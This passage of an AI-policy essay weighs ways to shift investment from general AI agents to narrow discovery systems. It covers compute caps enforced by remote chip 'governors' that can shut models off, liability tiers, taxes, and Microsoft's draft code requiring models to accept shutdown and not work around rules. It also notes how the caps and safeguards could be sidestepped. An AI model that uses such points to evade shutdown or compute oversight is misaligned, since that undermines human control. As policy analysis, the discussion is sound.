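People can steer investment by adding money to narrow discovery or by moving money away from general agents. Governments and donors already add money, which is relatively easy. The first half of premise 5 also requires moving money away from general agents, because better proof-search programs haven't replaced agents if there are just as many agents as before.

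Extra money for narrow systems does little to discourage developers from switching to agents. In the two-company model, a developer switches when its gain is larger than its expected loss in a disaster, and neither depends directly on what a government spends on protein prediction. A grant can still affect the gain indirectly. It reduces what developers earn from agents if, for example, hospitals buy a specialised diagnostic model instead of an agent. It increases those earnings if agents can use the new tool, or if a company can train a general model on the new verifier. In mathematics and software, which have most of the good verifiers, the increase is probably larger.

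### Public and philanthropic money

Aguirre wants the US government to launch an "Apollo project" for secure AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Keep The Future Human suggests four parts: security mechanisms in AI chips, better formal verification methods, a national effort to rewrite existing software in verifiably secure form, and investment in AI for science. Only the last would fund discovery directly. The Department of Energy would run that part with the country's main funders of basic science and medical research.

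The closest existing programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025 under the Department of Energy. The order calls for scientific models and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the department's partners. Britain funds a similar mixture of scientific models and agents.

| Programme | Sum announced | What it pays for |
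|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission (US) | Over $320 million in December 2025 | Scientific models, data, automated laboratories and agents |
| AI for Science Strategy (UK government, November 2025) | Up to £137 million | Data, computing and research across many kinds of AI |
| OpenBind (UK) | Up to £8 million | Measurements of how molecules bind to proteins, for training drug-discovery models |
| ARIA's "AI scientist" projects (UK) | About £6 million for 12 teams | Agents that plan and run experiments |
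| AI for Math Fund (Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets) | $18 million for 29 projects in September 2025 | Tools, data and research, much of it involving Lean |

Only OpenBind is clearly an investment in narrow systems. The mathematics grants fund resources that both narrow provers and general agents can use. A funder could require grantees to confine their generators, but that condition would not apply to anyone who later downloads the results. Public funding for data still has a strong record. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories, many of them publicly funded, had spent decades measuring and sharing.

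### How a computing cap would work

Aguirre proposes a legal limit of 10^27 FLOP on the computation used to make any model (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and a second limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on the speed at which it runs. No model had reached the first limit in March 2025. Aguirre estimates that the speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of that size would reach the first limit after about four months of training.

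Enforcement would rely on the chips. Developers would register any training run above 10^25 FLOP, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor", such as the chip maker, to keep computing. The governor could switch a model off by withholding permission. It could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds would mean the chip is at most 300 km away.

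The cap would hardly affect most narrow systems. AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 of Google's processor cores for about 11 days, using less than 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1/100,000 of the limit. Aguirre expects companies that can't build bigger models to invest in smaller, more specialised ones. They could also spend the money on turning the models they are allowed to build into better agents. Aguirre's total includes fine-tuning and data preparation, so companies couldn't avoid the cap by moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning, as Jared Kaplan feared they would under OpenAI's proposal.

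The speed limit is looser than it looks. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. If their model used a trillion of its weights for each token, this took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or an average of about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second, which is less than a hundredth of the limit. The model's real size is not public, and this estimate leaves out the computing used for reading, but 10,000 agents could quite possibly have done the same work legally.

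The training cap would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computing needed for frontier models falls at the same rate, a cap set in March 2025 would have had to fall fivefold by December 2026 to keep models of the same ability out of reach, and about a hundredfold in five years. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and wants regulators to be able to lower them.

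Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, measured by computing. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called this "a big limitation". Microsoft did not turn to developing narrow systems under the cap, because it could sell products that used OpenAI's general models. The companies later renegotiated, and Suleyman set up a superintelligence team. A cap on one company can move the work to another, so a legal cap would have to cover every company.

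### Liability with safe harbours

Aguirre's liability rules would make agents more expensive without banning them. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, so victims would have to show that the system caused the harm but not that anyone was at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible company. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop.

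A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is narrow, weak, passive or guaranteed safe, or that it used far less computing than the caps allow. Suppose an agent and a narrow system each have a 1% chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage, and that victims can prove fault in one case out of five. The narrow system's developer would expect to pay $20 million a year, while the agent's developer, who is liable even without proof of fault, would expect to pay $100 million. The difference works like an $80 million annual tax on the agent.

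This incentive ends when the damage is more than a company can pay. Aguirre therefore regards liability as a quick first step and wants licensing to follow. Under the proposed tiers, developers could train a model that is strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence without permission. They would have to register a model strong in two, and get a safety plan approved before training one strong in all three. Anything above the computing caps would be illegal until countries agreed to raise them.

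### Acemoglu's taxes and subsidies

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, would rely more on prices. His essay "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right" appeared in July 2026 in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*, and Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026) is a Chinese translation. Acemoglu argues that developers are wasting AI's potential by trying to imitate human intelligence. In his view, people learn from a few examples and from each other, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data, so AI should complement people, for example by helping teachers predict which students will have difficulty. According to magCulture's *The Humanist Review of AI #1*, Microsoft AI funds the magazine and Suleyman is its publisher, so Microsoft AI has a commercial interest in this kind of argument.

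Acemoglu proposes equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and markets in which experts can sell high-quality data. To see the effect of equal tax rates, suppose a worker can do a job for $100 before tax and an AI system for $110. If labour is taxed at 25% and capital at 5%, the worker costs $125 and the AI $115.50, so the company chooses the AI even though it uses more resources. If both are taxed at 15%, the worker costs $115 and the AI $126.50.

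Equal tax rates on labour and capital would discourage AI that replaces people, and general agents are the most likely to do that. But they would not distinguish between narrow and general systems. A company can't hire people to test a billion candidate algorithms, so a higher tax on capital would only make that search more expensive. The advertising tax has a similar problem, because Google's advertising income helps to pay for AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve as well as Gemini. Subsidised projects and data markets suit narrow discovery better, unless developers of general models become the main buyers of the data.

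Subsidies also need a definition of what qualifies. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It suggests nine directions for policy, including investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and legal protection for workers' expertise. The economist Joshua Gans objects that after reading the paper he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is. A subsidy office would have the same difficulty, because a tool that makes one radiologist more valuable may let a hospital employ fewer radiologists.

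Pro-worker AI overlaps somewhat with narrow AI. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* recommends "domain-specific, reliable AI systems" and gives the example of a tool that helps electricians find faults. Such a tool could be narrow, but no automatic verifier would certify its advice. Conversely, a proof-search program whose proofs pass every check might still make some mathematicians' skills less valuable. Acemoglu's policies could therefore support tool AI while doing little for discovery systems with automatic verifiers.

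### Microsoft's domain-specific superintelligence

Suleyman has promised to steer Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, in roughly the direction that advocates of narrow systems want. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026) adds that developers must avoid systems that can endlessly improve and change their own purposes. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

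Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, which diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors diagnosed about 20%. The task is narrow, but the system is a harness that makes general language models act as a panel of doctors, and it performed best with OpenAI's o3. Suleyman also wants to give everyone a very general product, an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done.

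Microsoft's investment plans are broad too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes Suleyman as saying the company has to "train frontier models of all scales". Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interprets Microsoft's new team as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI. Suleyman admits that less safe models may develop faster and that companies and governments would have to coordinate to solve this.

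On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. The 37-page draft will guide development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). In Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Suleyman calls it a constitution of sorts. THE Journal reported that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Such rules could make general agents safer if training instils them reliably, but they neither require any model to be narrow nor redirect any investment.

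### Four tests for narrowness

Liability rules, licences and targeted subsidies all need a legal test for which systems count as narrow. Three cases help compare possible tests: AlphaFold, AlphaEvolve, and a general agent that releases only Lean proofs. A sensible law would regulate AlphaFold lightly. It would permit AlphaEvolve's fixed loop but still regulate the Gemini models inside it. It would treat the Lean agent as a general agent unless the developer had confined it, because the agent could do damage before releasing a proof.

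| Test for lighter treatment | AlphaFold | AlphaEvolve | General agent that releases only Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little training compute | Passes | Fails, if Gemini's training counts | Fails if its model is large, passes if it is small |
| Narrow competence | Passes | Fails | Passes if judged by its product, fails if judged by its model |
| Little autonomy | Passes | Unclear | Fails |
| Releases only checked output | Fails | Passes | Passes |

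The computing test is the easiest to apply. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, the computing of every model that contributed to an output counts towards that output's total, so AlphaEvolve would be treated much like an agent built on Gemini. So would AlphaProof, because Gemini translated its training problems into Lean, even though AlphaProof can only suggest steps in a proof. A small but competent agent would get lighter treatment, and so would a small model for designing viruses. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded, addressed the virus problem by setting a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at 10^23 FLOP instead of the 10^26 that applied to most models.

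The result of a competence test depends on what counts as a separate domain. Aguirre lists both GPT-4 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and video games, as examples of strong generality. MuZero would therefore face stricter rules than AlphaFold, even though it only plays games. Judging a system by its stated purpose would be worse, because a company could describe a very capable general agent as a theorem prover.

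Autonomy is closer to what advocates fear, but it is hard to measure. AlphaEvolve, for example, runs unattended but can edit only code marked for editing. Aguirre would also count a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, which would include almost any strong chatbot. He admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily turn into an agent.

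The output test is closest to the idea of verifier-gated discovery, but it performs worst of the tests. AlphaFold fails it because its predictions have no automatic verifier, and the Lean agent passes it no matter how much the agent can do during its search.

A better rule would depend on both what the model could do after modest changes and what its installation allows it to affect. AlphaFold would qualify on the first criterion. AlphaEvolve could qualify on the second if Gemini could only send edits to the evaluator, but the company would still need a licence for Gemini itself. The Lean agent would qualify only if it were equally well confined. Biosafety rules similarly depend on both the organism and the laboratory. The drawback is that inspectors would have to keep checking a model's permissions, because a developer can change them in minutes.

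### What current law says

The European Union's AI Act already separates general-purpose models from others. It defines them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

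This handles AlphaFold correctly, because AlphaFold is small and doesn't generate language. It also rightly attaches the main duties for AlphaEvolve to Gemini. The Lean agent is a harder case because the Act exempts AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A company that trained a powerful agent only to do mathematics in-house could argue that the Act doesn't apply, though the argument would be weaker for an agent built on a commercial model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly covers models that are both broadly adaptable and trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

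Both laws give developers of general models extra duties, which makes narrow models slightly cheaper by comparison, but neither is meant to move investment towards narrow systems. Aguirre thinks the EU Act does little to reduce the risks of AGI, partly because it is hard to enforce against American companies and exempts military AI.

### An international agreement

Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop training runs above the cap, while warning that it might lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. It would then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries to create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out.

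Such an agency would find it far easier to count chips than to tell whether they were running a weather model or a thousand agents. Aguirre suggests hardware that produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing that went into a model. A developer could use this proof to show that a model had learned only from protein data, without handing over the model. That would work well for AlphaFold but not for AlphaEvolve, which generates its candidates with a general-purpose model.

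Open-weight models are a more serious obstacle. Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind the best American ones, and some are very cheap to run. Nobody can withdraw a model once it is published, and users can turn one into an agent on a cluster too small for Aguirre's rules to cover. An agreement could limit future models only if China also stopped its companies from publishing the most powerful ones. Those companies attract users by being open, so they would probably resist. Aguirre would give open models no exemption and have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can.

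Control over chips may weaken too. Aguirre's plan relies on one Dutch company, ASML, making the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufacturing most of those chips. Huawei's AI chips give China a partial alternative, so an agreement would need China's active help as well as American export controls.

### Unenforceable or harmful?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that governments can't keep powerful AI in a few hands for long, because the cost of training a given capability keeps falling. They also think trying would do harm by concentrating power in a few companies and leaving society dependent on a few systems that might fail. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

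Aguirre replies that the rules would cover only a handful of companies and large clusters, and that Apple and Intel already lock or unlock hardware features remotely. The governor would measure how much computing a cluster does without seeing its data or models. Aguirre also expects the caps to weaken, but defends them as a way to gain time. The reply is reasonable for training runs that need 100,000 chips, but it doesn't work for agents that people can already run on a few machines. Aguirre shares the worry about concentration of power and proposes publicly owned and non-profit AI developers, which would need substantial public money.

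Some critics doubt that governments should choose the direction of technology. Noah Smith of the blog Noahpinion writes in *Book review* that the historical examples in Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* don't support their story of technologists who invented the wrong things and hurt workers. If experts can't identify the wrong technologies in hindsight, officials will struggle to do it in advance. This objection applies most strongly to detailed subsidies for "pro-worker" products and less to strict liability, which lets companies choose what to build and only requires a court to decide who caused the damage. But a court can't collect from an anonymous person who downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent.
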